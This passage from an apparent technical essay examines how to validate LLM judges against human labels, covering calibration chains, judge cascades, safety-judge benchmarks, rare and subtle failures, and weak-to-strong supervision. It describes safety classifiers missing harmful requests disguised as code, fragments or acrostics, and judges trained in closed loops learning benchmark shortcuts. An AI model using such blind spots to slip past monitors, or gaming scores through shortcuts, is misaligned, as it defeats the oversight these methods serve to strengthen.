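A third model could settle the disagreements more cheaply, but it might have the same blind spots. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find bad labels in BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is supposed to be grammatical. People's judgements failed to support the intended label on 5.5% of pairs. One person working alone caught 47% of these pairs but raised more false alarms than a panel of model judges, which caught only 11%.

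Having people label a random sample of the data avoids relying on any model's accuracy. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that combines judges' labels with human labels on such a sample. One experiment made all the judges fail together on about 8% of items, and the method's conclusions remained statistically valid. This validity came from the random human checks, and better judges reduced the number of human labels needed.

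### Calibration chains in metrology

Metrology, the science of measurement, routinely uses chains of instruments, each checked against the next. A factory checks its scales with its own weights, a calibration laboratory checks those weights against more accurate ones, and a national institute checks the laboratory's. Metrologists call a result traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a recognised reference and each calibration adds a stated uncertainty.

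If the errors in the links are independent, their uncertainties combine as

total uncertainty = √(*u*<sub>1</sub>² + *u*<sub>2</sub>² + *u*<sub>3</sub>²)

If the links in a calibration chain have independent uncertainties of 1, 2 and 5 milligrams, the total uncertainty is 5.5 milligrams, about 10% more than that of the last link alone. Laboratories often look for a reference about four times as accurate as the instrument they are testing. Such a reference adds only about 3% to the total uncertainty.

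Evaluators could usefully copy the documentation. For each judge, they would record which labels or judge served as its reference, how many outputs the test covered, and how far its verdicts could be from people's after all the links in the chain. But the arithmetic doesn't carry over to judges, for several reasons.

In a calibration chain, the better instrument checks the worse one, whereas in a chain of judges the new judge is often more capable than the one checking it. Metrologists also have good reason to treat many errors as independent, because a scale doesn't pick up defects from the weight used to test it. A new judge may share the old one's errors because it may have been trained on the same text, or even on the old judge's verdicts.

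A judge's accuracy also depends on the outputs it grades, whereas a weight has much the same mass whatever the factory weighs with it. A low error rate on short answers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on long ones. For these reasons, an evaluator can't simply combine the error rates from each link with the square-root formula. Without human labels further down the chain, the safe limit on the combined error rate is their sum.

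### A cheap judge calibrated against a stronger one

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) built a two-judge system to monitor AI products. A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every output, and a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores only a sample. At Li's prices, scoring a million outputs would cost about $195 with the cheap judge and $1,560 with the strong one.

Li tested how well the cheap judge could replace the strong one on answers from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings. Both judges scored five qualities of each answer, and Li rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Li fitted a simple correction for each quality on 600 answers, then tested the corrections on another 600. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the strong judge and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Li used in place of the strong judge in another experiment.

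| Quality | Cheap judge's average excess | Correlation, cheap and strong | Error removed by correction | Correlation, strong and its replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.13 | 0.81 | 19% | 0.88 |
| Correctness | +0.01 | 0.81 | 6% | 0.86 |
| Coherence | −0.02 | 0.63 | 16% | 0.76 |
| Complexity | +0.16 | 0.54 | 54% | 0.59 |
| Verbosity | +0.22 | 0.23 | 49% | 0.46 |

The corrections removed most of the cheap judge's tendency to score too high, but Li notes that calibration "cannot create resolution it never had". A large fall in error can therefore mislead. For verbosity, the correction halved the error even though the cheap judge's scores barely distinguished the answers the strong judge rated as wordy from the rest. It did so mainly by moving every score close to the strong judge's average, and a constant score would have reduced the error by about as much.

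The last column suggests that the reference was also unreliable on verbosity, since the strong judge and its replacement often ordered the answers differently. The strong judge also agreed least with people on this quality. Both links of the chain were therefore weakest on verbosity, which an overall average would have hidden.

None of the figures in the table compare the cheap judge with people. For judges that give scores, if the correlation is *a* in one link and *b* in the next, the correlation between the last judge and people lies in the range

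*a* × *b* ± √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)]

If the strong judge's helpfulness scores correlated with people's at 0.80, the cheap judge's scores could correlate with people's anywhere from 0.30 to 1.00. HelpSteer2 already has human ratings, so a direct comparison would have been easy. Li instead used those ratings to detect when the strong judge changes.

### A Chinese safety benchmark with model-made labels

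In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used strong models to label a test set for other judges, and people checked part of the work. Their benchmark, C-SafeQA, contains 37,660 responses by four models to risky questions in Chinese. Many of the questions disguise the harmful request, for example by putting it in code or splitting it into fragments.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each labelled every response as safe, unsafe or disputed. How much human checking followed depended on how far they agreed:

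| Verdicts of the three models | Label before human checking | Share checked by experts |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | Their shared verdict | 20% |
| Two against one | Decided by Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% |
| All different | Decided by Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |

Three safety experts labelled the chosen responses independently, and their final verdict replaced the models'. Yang and colleagues then tested seven specialised safety judges against the finished labels. These four show how much the results varied on the disguised questions:

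| Judge | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3Guard, counting "disputed" as unsafe | 60% | 15% | 0.45 |
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 0.20 |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | −0.25 |

None of the seven judges caught more than 26% of the unsafe responses on the two kinds of acrostic question, where the first character of each line spells out the harmful message. The test exposed this weakness only because the labels came from a source that didn't share it. If the models that made the labels had also missed these messages, and no expert had checked the responses, the judges would have looked accurate.

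The experts mainly check disagreements, but they also check a fifth of the unanimous verdicts, so they can find mistakes that all three models made. They can't correct such mistakes in the other four fifths, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that systematic shared errors may remain. The paper doesn't report how often the experts overturned unanimous verdicts, which would show how serious this problem is.

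Even a low rate of wrong "safe" labels could matter. About 28,000 responses to disguised questions are labelled "safe" and 7,000 are labelled "unsafe". If 3% of the "safe" labels were wrong, another 840 responses would be unsafe. YuFeng-XGuard's measured figure is 64%, but the true figure could then be anywhere from 57% to 67%, depending on how many of those 840 it had flagged.

Yang and colleagues kept the models that made the labels separate from the seven judges they tested, and advise others to do the same. Otherwise, a judge would get credit for agreeing with its own labels.

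### Judges trained on their own verdicts

Some methods train the next version of a judge on the model's own verdicts, which turns the chain of judges into a loop. The Self-Taught Evaluator, which Meta researchers introduced in 2024, works this way. According to *Self-Taught Evaluator automates LLM-as-a-Judge training*, the method starts with instructions written by people. A model writes a good and a bad answer to each instruction, then judges the pair and explains its choice. The explanations that lead to the intended verdict become training data for a new judge, and the process repeats with that judge.

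The method discards verdicts that pick the answer meant to be bad, so the new judge learns from only some of its predecessor's verdicts. The remaining verdicts are right only if that answer really is worse. Evaluators make the same assumption when they plant defects in outputs. The method also needs a starting model that already judges fairly well. In Meta's experiments, a judge based on Llama 3 70B was competitive with judges trained on human labels.

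Wu and colleagues published Meta-Rewarding, in which a model judges its own judgements, in the same year. Both methods showed that judges can improve without new human labels for training. Goel and colleagues later found that more capable models share more mistakes, which is a reason not to use such judges without a human check. The newsletter also warns that models trained in closed loops can learn shortcuts that raise benchmark scores but fail on real data. An evaluator can still qualify a judge trained this way directly against human labels, which would reveal such a shortcut if the seed set contained outputs on which the shortcut fails.

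### Labels for a search engine at Dropbox

Dropbox Dash searches a company's files and messages. *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance* (Meyerzon, 2026) describes how Dropbox trains the model that ranks the results. A small group of people rate documents from 1 to 5 for relevance to a query. Engineers tune a judge on those ratings, and once it performs well enough, it produces hundreds of thousands or even millions of ratings for training the ranking model.

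Dropbox has good practical reasons for this chain, since it doesn't let its reviewers read customers' data and the judge is too slow to rank results while a user waits. But the ranking model can learn the judge's mistakes. For example, "diet sprite" is Dropbox's internal name for a tool for managing staff performance. A judge that interpreted the name as a soft drink would rate the right documents as irrelevant, and the ranking model would be trained to rank them low. A test of the ranking model against the judge's ratings would count those low rankings as correct.

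To address this, Dropbox gives the judge search tools for looking up unfamiliar terms and compares the judge's ratings with what users do. If users click on documents that the judge rated as irrelevant, or keep skipping ones it rated highly, people review those cases. Clicks are an imperfect measure of relevance, but they don't come from another judge, so they can expose mistakes that would stay hidden in a chain of judges.

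Dropbox went back to human ratings to tune a cheaper relevance judge. Wang and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, explain that the company's best judge used OpenAI's o3, which was too expensive to run at the scale it needed. Dropbox switched to gpt-oss-120b, an open model, but the instructions written for o3 worked less well on it. The company then used DSPy, a tool that revises instructions automatically, to bring the new judge's ratings closer to people's.

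The judge's error fell from 8.83 with the old instructions to 4.86 with the new ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. If 100 stands for the largest possible squared error, the typical gap between the judge and a person fell from about 1.2 rating points to about 0.9. Dropbox could also label 10 to 100 times as much data for the same money. The two error figures compare only the instructions, so they don't show whether the cheap judge matches o3.

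Direct qualification also helped Dropbox reject a judge quickly. Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model, at first gave 358 of 856 answers in an unreadable format. Better instructions reduced this to nine, but its ratings still differed too much from people's for the most demanding work. Tuning against human ratings can also overfit. DSPy sometimes copied usernames and phrases from the examples into the instructions. This copying improved the score on the examples but not on new documents, so the engineers banned it.

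### A cascade with human labels for every judge

An evaluator can use a series of judges without testing any of them against another. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) describes such a system for choosing the better of two answers. A cheap judge assesses each pair first and gives a verdict if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, the pair goes to a stronger judge and then, if necessary, to the strongest. If that judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

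The evaluator uses human labels to set how confident a judge has to be. The evaluator chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and starts with a very high confidence threshold. They then count how often the judge's verdicts above that threshold differ from the human labels, and calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. If the limit is below 10%, they try a lower threshold, and they stop when the limit rises above 10%.

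For example, suppose a judge is confident about 200 labelled pairs at one threshold and disagrees with people on 12 of them. With a 10% risk of error, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. At the next threshold, the judge is confident about 260 pairs and disagrees on 22. The measured rate is only 8.5%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the evaluator keeps the previous threshold.

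The method needs a useful measure of confidence, but judges tend to be overconfident. The system therefore shows the judge a few preferences from one human labeller and asks for a verdict, then repeats this with examples from other labellers. If the verdicts differ, confidence is low. With GPT-4, this roughly halved the gap between the judge's stated confidence and its agreement with people.

An experiment on summaries set a target of 90% agreement and used Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, all now old. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs. It gave a verdict on 56% of the pairs, and the two cheaper judges supplied more than half of those verdicts. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it never reached the target. When the evaluator set GPT-4's threshold from the measured rate instead of the upper limit, fewer than half of the runs met the target.

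The main drawback is that the cascade can leave many pairs undecided. It decided 78% of pairs with a target of 80%, but only 29% with a target of 95%. The undecided pairs are probably harder than the rest, so an evaluator can't drop them and treat the remainder as typical. The guarantee also applies only to the average over the pairs the cascade decides, so the cascade could be wrong much more than 10% of the time on one kind of summary and still meet the target overall.

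## What the seed set leaves unknown about discrimination

Testing every judge directly against human labels avoids the errors that can build up along a chain of judges. But even a well-labelled seed set drawn from the right outputs measures only a judge's average discrimination over a mixture of outputs. A judge with a good average can still miss most of the subtle faults or rank two similar models in the wrong order.

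### Small differences between models

Because Judge A shrinks real differences to 0.60 of their size, a 2-point gap between models with true pass rates of 80% and 82% becomes 1.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs Judge A's verdicts on about 18,000 outputs per model. With human labels, the evaluator would need about 6,000 per model.

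The evaluator could easily collect that many verdicts. The harder problem is the assumption that Judge A has the same error rates on both models. If its specificity were 0.64 on the weaker model and 0.70 on the stronger one, it would pass 79.2% of both models' outputs and the gap would disappear. A difference of 1.5 points in sensitivity would have the same effect. Judge A's seed set can't rule out such a difference in specificity, because with 100 bad outputs the confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.78. Reliably detecting a 6-point difference in specificity takes about 960 bad outputs from each model, and people would have to label about 5,000 random outputs per model to find them. With slightly more than 5,000 labels per model, the evaluator could compare the models without a judge.

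*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) measured how well popular automated evaluators order models of similar quality. It compared each evaluator's ranking with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, using Kendall's tau. Without ties, tau is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The study then recalculated tau using only pairs that the evaluator itself had scored close together.

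| Evaluator | Tau, all pairs | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which adjusts for judges' preference for long answers, ordered about 93% of all pairs of models as people did. Among pairs whose scores were within 2 points of each other, it matched people on only about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. According to Xu and colleagues, recent papers typically report improvements of about 2 points on this benchmark.

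Even an unbiased judge would have shown some of this drop. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so if each comparison were a simple win or loss, sampling error alone would typically move a win rate near 50% by 1.8 points. The human ranking has errors too, and they matter most for close pairs. More prompts would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't remove a bias towards one of the models.

Part of the trouble comes from comparing every model's answers with those of a single reference model, as AlpacaEval's judge does. If the reference is far stronger than two other models, it beats both almost every time, and their scores can't show which is better. The same problem arises with human voters. When Xu and colleagues ranked models using only people's votes on comparisons with one reference model, the correlation with the official Chatbot Arena ranking was between 0.40 and 0.58, although the smaller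 number of votes may partly explain the low correlation.

WildBench, another benchmark, averages results from three reference models. For pairs within 2 points, the average gave a tau of 0.46, while each reference alone gave zero or less. These figures probably rest on very few pairs, because elsewhere in the paper the researchers left out WildBench's closest comparisons for having fewer than 15 pairs. Spreading a fixed number of AlpacaEval comparisons over several references brought no consistent gain.

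An evaluator choosing between successive versions of a chatbot should therefore test the judge on pairs of versions that are about as close as those it will compare.

### Rare failures

Suppose a judge has to catch chatbot answers that overlook a medical emergency. The evaluator tests it on *k* such answers, and it catches them all. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The highest miss rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

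*m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*k*</sup> ≈ 3/*k*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failing examples, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A test with 30 emergencies can't rule out a miss rate of nearly one in ten. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 failing examples with no misses, or about 475 with one miss. Good judges will often fall short of this standard, since a judge with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 300.

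A few labelling errors also matter at this level. If people wrongly labelled three harmless answers as failures, a perfect judge would appear to miss three of the 300, and the highest plausible miss rate would rise to 2.6%.

If a failure occurs in one answer in 500, people would have to read about 150,000 random answers to find 300 examples. Evaluators therefore oversample failures, for example by searching for keywords, following up complaints or writing prompts that are likely to cause them. Specificity doesn't depend on how common bad outputs are, so 300 failures found this way can give as precise an estimate of it as 300 found at random.

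A seed set built from failures that people found estimates the judge's specificity accurately only if those failures are as easy for the judge to catch as the ones people missed. Suppose that complaints reveal half of all failures, and that the judge catches 99% of these but only 60% of the rest. A seed set built from complaints would put the judge's specificity at 0.99, when the true figure is about 0.80. Planted defects may also differ from the missed failures in how easy they are to catch.

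Sampling with known probabilities avoids the assumption, but people may still have to label many answers to get a precise estimate. An evaluator could have people label every answer that a broad keyword search picks out, along with a random 1% of the others, and count each answer in that random sample as 100. Suppose the search finds 150 failures, all of which the judge caught, and the random sample contains one more, which the judge missed. The estimated miss rate is then 100 out of 250, or 40%, but it would have been zero if that one answer hadn't been in the sample.

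### Subtle defects

Diagnostic tests in medicine have a related problem called spectrum bias. A test looks better in a study that compares very sick patients with healthy volunteers than in a clinic, where many patients have early or mild disease. Ransohoff and Feinstein, who described the problem in 1978, gave as one example a blood test for bowel cancer that detected almost all advanced cancers in early research but missed many at earlier stages.

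A seed set drawn from the right population has the right mix of severe and mild cases, so its average is correct for that mix. The average still conceals how the judge does on each kind. Judge A caught 70 of 100 bad outputs, and the details might look like this:

| Fault | Bad outputs | Caught | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 60 | 57 (95%) | 0.85 |
| Subtle | 40 | 13 (33%) | 0.23 |
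| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 0.60 |

Of the 30 bad outputs that Judge A missed, 27 had subtle faults. In this example, the judge is least helpful with subtle faults, which are the ones customers most need help finding because they can often spot obvious faults themselves.

To find out, evaluators can ask labellers to record how hard each fault was to spot before anyone runs the judge, because sorting the outputs afterwards by whether the judge missed them would be circular. The groups are small, so the estimates are imprecise. With 13 of 40 subtle faults caught, the 95% interval for specificity on those faults runs from 0.20 to 0.48. Each further group needs its own labels.

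Once the groups exist, an evaluator can also use them to correct a pass rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a correction that accounts for the judge's error rates, and a stratified version that lets those rates differ between kinds of output.

### Separate criteria

Evaluators often ask one judge to rate several qualities at once, but good performance on one quality is weak evidence of good performance on another. In a clinical study from Rwanda, published in npj Digital Medicine, automated judges matched clinicians on some criteria but gave almost uniform ratings on demographic bias, so those ratings contained very little information about which answers were biased.

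Nearly uniform ratings can still produce high agreement if biased answers are rare. The ratings could also be correct, but the study would then have had too few biased answers to test whether a judge would notice one.

Averaging over criteria makes such a failure hard to see. A judge with a discrimination of 0.70 on nine criteria and zero on the tenth averages 0.63, so it looks fairly good at everything. Forum AI's engineers would likewise have learned much less from a single figure than they did from separate results for each question.

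Testing a judge on each criterion separately requires enough outputs that fail that criterion. A seed set with 100 bad outputs might include only four that are bad because of demographic bias. Even if the judge catches all four, its miss rate on biased answers could be as high as 53%.

### Information the judge never sees

A judge might also miss a fault because its input doesn't reveal it. For example, suppose a chatbot answers questions from a company's documents and says "Refunds are available for 30 days." That sentence is faithful if the document says 30 days and wrong if it says 14. A judge that sees only the sentence is equally likely to pass it in either case, so its discrimination between the two is zero. A more capable judge has the same problem, unless it knows the company's policy from another source.

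*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a real case in which a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this answer flagged no problems in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

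Three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more were tested on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims with source documents. Their discrimination was 0.13 to 0.17 without the source and 0.55 to 0.59 with it, so including the source mattered much more than choosing a more expensive judge.

In one experiment, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found errors at 98% of the rate it did with the full text. A plausible but wrong document of the same length, given in place of the source, raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed most of the precision gained from the article, perhaps because a good summary can differ from the reference in many ways.

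Kumar and colleagues work at Hosho, a company, and their paper is a preprint. They wrote down their predictions before running the experiments and report that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the threshold they had set, so their theory has weak support. But the effect of showing the source is large and has a simple explanation.

A seed set may not reveal this problem, even if the labellers had the source. Judge A's 70 catches could also have come from 80 faults visible in the output, of which it caught 68, and 20 that only the source reveals, of which it caught 2. Its overall specificity would still be 0.70. But it would have failed only 10% of the outputs in the second group, the same rate at which it fails good outputs, so it would discriminate no better than chance on these faults. If the labellers didn't have the source either, they would have passed most of those 20 outputs,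 and Judge A would have looked even better.

For a question with one right answer, the missing information may be the answer itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked finance professionals to write 160 difficult questions with reference answers, which took about an hour per question. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer. This let the researchers compare how well a model judged other answers when it had got the question right and when it had got it wrong.

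In one task, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. The table gives the judge's kappa with the experts.

| Judge | Questions it got right | Questions it got wrong | Questions it got wrong, with the experts' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
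| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Every pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer, so the kappas in different columns are reasonably comparable. All five judges did much worse on questions they couldn't answer, and showing them the experts' answer removed most or all of the difference. GPT-4o had answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so an average over all the finance questions would mostly reflect the ones it judged well.

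These models are now old, and current ones could answer more of the questions. But current models would probably still be weaker at judging answers to the questions they get wrong themselves, and those are the questions that matter when an evaluator wants to know whether a new model is more capable than the judge.

Letting the judge write its own answer first doesn't solve the problem. Doing so lowered GPT-4o's kappa from 0.30 to 0.16 on the questions it had got wrong. A reference answer from another model is also risky unless somebody checks it. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or badly reasoned. Checked answers from a model worked nearly as well as answers written by experts, so correcting a model's answers can save some effort.

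A qualification therefore covers a judge together with the information it is given. If the evaluator gives the judge the source or a correct answer during testing but not in later use, the test results no longer apply.

### Work that people can't label reliably

People can't label some outputs, even with enough time and the right documents. In *No Free Labels*, 14% of the answers ended with no agreed verdict, although the questions were meant to have unambiguous answers and most of the markers were finance professionals. The study left those answers out. If a judge is right on 90% of the other 86%, its accuracy on the full set could be from 77% to 91%, and the labels can't narrow that range.

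People can also be confident in a wrong verdict. *JudgeBench*, a set of difficult answer pairs, bases its labels on objective correctness because crowdsourced preferences on harder tasks are a poor guide to which answer is factually and logically right.

OpenAI's mathematical results from October 2026 show how large the gap can become. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Only about 42% of the main results came with a computer-checkable proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

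OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected two related papers. The company also revised 14 others, some because of problems with the proofs, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

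Experts can check such work, but slowly. In February 2026 OpenAI submitted attempts at ten research-level problems, and it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In August it published ten more results, a manageable number, all with Lean proofs, and accepted responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. For the October release, it warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

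Suppose somebody wants to qualify a judge that decides whether the proofs in such manuscripts are correct. The obvious seed set would be the results with Lean proofs. If Lean accepts a proof, the result is a good example, so this set could measure the judge's sensitivity. But it would contain no bad examples, so a judge that passes every manuscript would get a perfect score. A manuscript without a Lean proof isn't necessarily a bad example, because its argument may be correct but difficult to formalise.

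The known errors supply very few bad examples. Three withdrawals go back to one sign error, so they are closer to one example than to three. Somebody also found these errors within a day, so we can learn little from them about errors that would take a specialist months to find. The collection also isn't a random sample of the model's work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that the company published the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants it to release the problems that the model failed to solve as well.

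Even the good examples need careful labelling. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge examined OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The team found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Whatever the explanation, a label that is right for the Lean proof may be wrong for the manuscript that the judge reads.

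Labels on easier mathematics would be simple to collect, but a judge could do well on them in several ways. One judge might follow each step and find the gaps. Another might recognise familiar results and pass proofs that are clear and conventional, which works as long as bad proofs tend to be badly written. Both could be right on 95% of undergraduate proofs, while on research papers the first might be right 90% of the time and the second 50%. Their results on the seed set would not show this difference. The confidence interval doesn't help, because it covers only the kind of proof that people labelled.

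The appearance of the October manuscripts is probably a poor guide to whether they are correct. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. If Sutherland is right that most of the results will hold up, a judge that relied on good writing would reject many correct ones.

### Weak supervisors and stronger models

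Researchers study a version of this problem by using a weak model in place of people. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, roughly at GPT-2's level. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 did considerably better than it would have if it had only learned to imitate its supervisor, mistakes included. With a change to the training that reinforced its own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5.

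The result was much less encouraging on the task closest to judging, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Ordinary training on the weak labels closed only about a tenth of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. These models are old, and an important difference from the real problem is that GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks, whereas nobody has written about the errors in a proof that no person understands. Burns and colleagues also had the correct labels, so they could measure how much the strong model had improved. An evaluator working with the October manuscripts might get an equally large improvement and have no way to measure it.

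It is often easier to confirm a specific error than to find it. If a judge rejects a 200-page proof because of a wrong sign on page 143, a mathematician might need only ten minutes to check that objection. People can therefore measure how often a judge's objections are right, even on work they couldn't have assessed alone. They still don't learn how many errors the judge missed. *Counsel* had the same limitation with its flags on AI agents.

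Debate uses the same advantage. Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. The models could quote the story, and a program verified the quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor the debate. Model judges scored 76% and 48%. The debaters made up for the judges' missing information, but it is less clear that they could make up for a lack of skill, because a disputed step in a proof may need an expert, while anyone who can read can use a quotation to settle a dispute about a story.

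Evaluators can also measure how discrimination changes as the problems get harder. If it is 0.80 on school problems, 0.75 on undergraduate ones and 0.40 on graduate ones, they have little reason to trust the judge on research. A steady 0.80 at all three levels would be encouraging, although the judge could still fail on research.

Some labels will only become available later, so an evaluator could run the judge on all 722 manuscripts now, seal its verdicts, and compare them with what mathematicians establish over the following years. This would test the judge on the work that matters, and the judge couldn't have learned the answers beforehand. But mathematicians will probably check the famous claims and the readable papers first, so for a long time the comparison would mostly test the judge on those.

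## Applying a qualification to new models, new judge versions and later dates

Suppose the customer-service company collects enough labels to qualify Judge A in January. By June, the chatbot has a new version, the provider has updated the model behind Judge A, and some customers now write in Spanish. The January results still apply only if the judge is the same (including its instructions, its pass mark and the information it receives), the chatbot gives the same kinds of good and bad answers, and people still use the same standard to separate good answers from bad ones.

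A judge's sensitivity and specificity can stay the same when the share of good outputs changes, because sensitivity depends only on the good outputs and specificity only on the bad ones. This holds if the judge is equally likely to err on every good output, and equally likely to err on every bad one.

Lee and colleagues rely on this when they claim that their correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, still works if the seed set and the new outputs have different pass rates. They simulated new outputs with a true pass rate of 50% and seed sets with pass rates from 25% to 75%. Their correction stayed unbiased throughout, but prediction-powered inference didn't, because it requires a random sample of the new outputs.

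The simulation assumes that the judge has the same error rates in both sets, which is the assumption most in doubt. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, response style or prompt type could change those rates, and suggest estimating them separately for groups such as short and long responses.

When the pass rate changes, the mix of faults often changes too. In the earlier breakdown, Judge A catches 95% of obvious faults and about a third of subtle ones. Of the old chatbot's answers, 12% have obvious faults, 8% have subtle ones and 80% are good. The developers then fix most of the obvious faults, so that 2% of answers have obvious faults and 8% still have subtle ones.

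| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 90% |
| Judge A's specificity | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Raw pass rate | 78% | 86.5% |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 80% | 94% |

The judge has not changed and still catches each kind of fault as well as before, but its specificity has fallen because most of the remaining faults are subtle. As a result, the correction overstates a real gain of 10 points as 14.

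### Reusing error rates for another model

A small difference in a judge's specificity between two models can hide a real gap between them, as in the earlier example, or create a false one. Suppose two models each fail 30% of the time and Judge A's sensitivity is 0.90 on both, but its specificity is 0.70 on the first and 0.66 on the second. Judge A passes 72.0% of the first model's outputs and 73.2% of the second's, a gap of 1.2 points even though the models are equally good.

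Correcting both scores with the first model's error rates divides the gap by the judge's discrimination of 0.60, which widens the gap to 2 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a general formula for the error in a model's corrected score when the error rates come from another model:

error = [*g* × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − *g*) × (difference in specificity)] / discrimination

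Here *g* is the new model's true pass rate, each difference is the new model's rate minus the borrowed rate, and the discrimination is the borrowed value.

Fiedler tested such borrowing on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The answer key replaced human labels. Fiedler treated Qwen as an existing model with labels and Gemma 3 as a new model without them. He estimated each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions, then used those rates to correct both models' scores on the rest.

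The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column shows prediction-powered inference with the same total number of labels, half from each model.

| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw gap | Corrected with Qwen's error rates | Labels from both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
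| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the corrected estimate put it far behind, with little apparent uncertainty. In all four rows, correcting with borrowed error rates gave a worse estimate than not correcting at all. Splitting the same total number of labels between the models worked much better, although it exaggerated Gemma 3's lead in biology.

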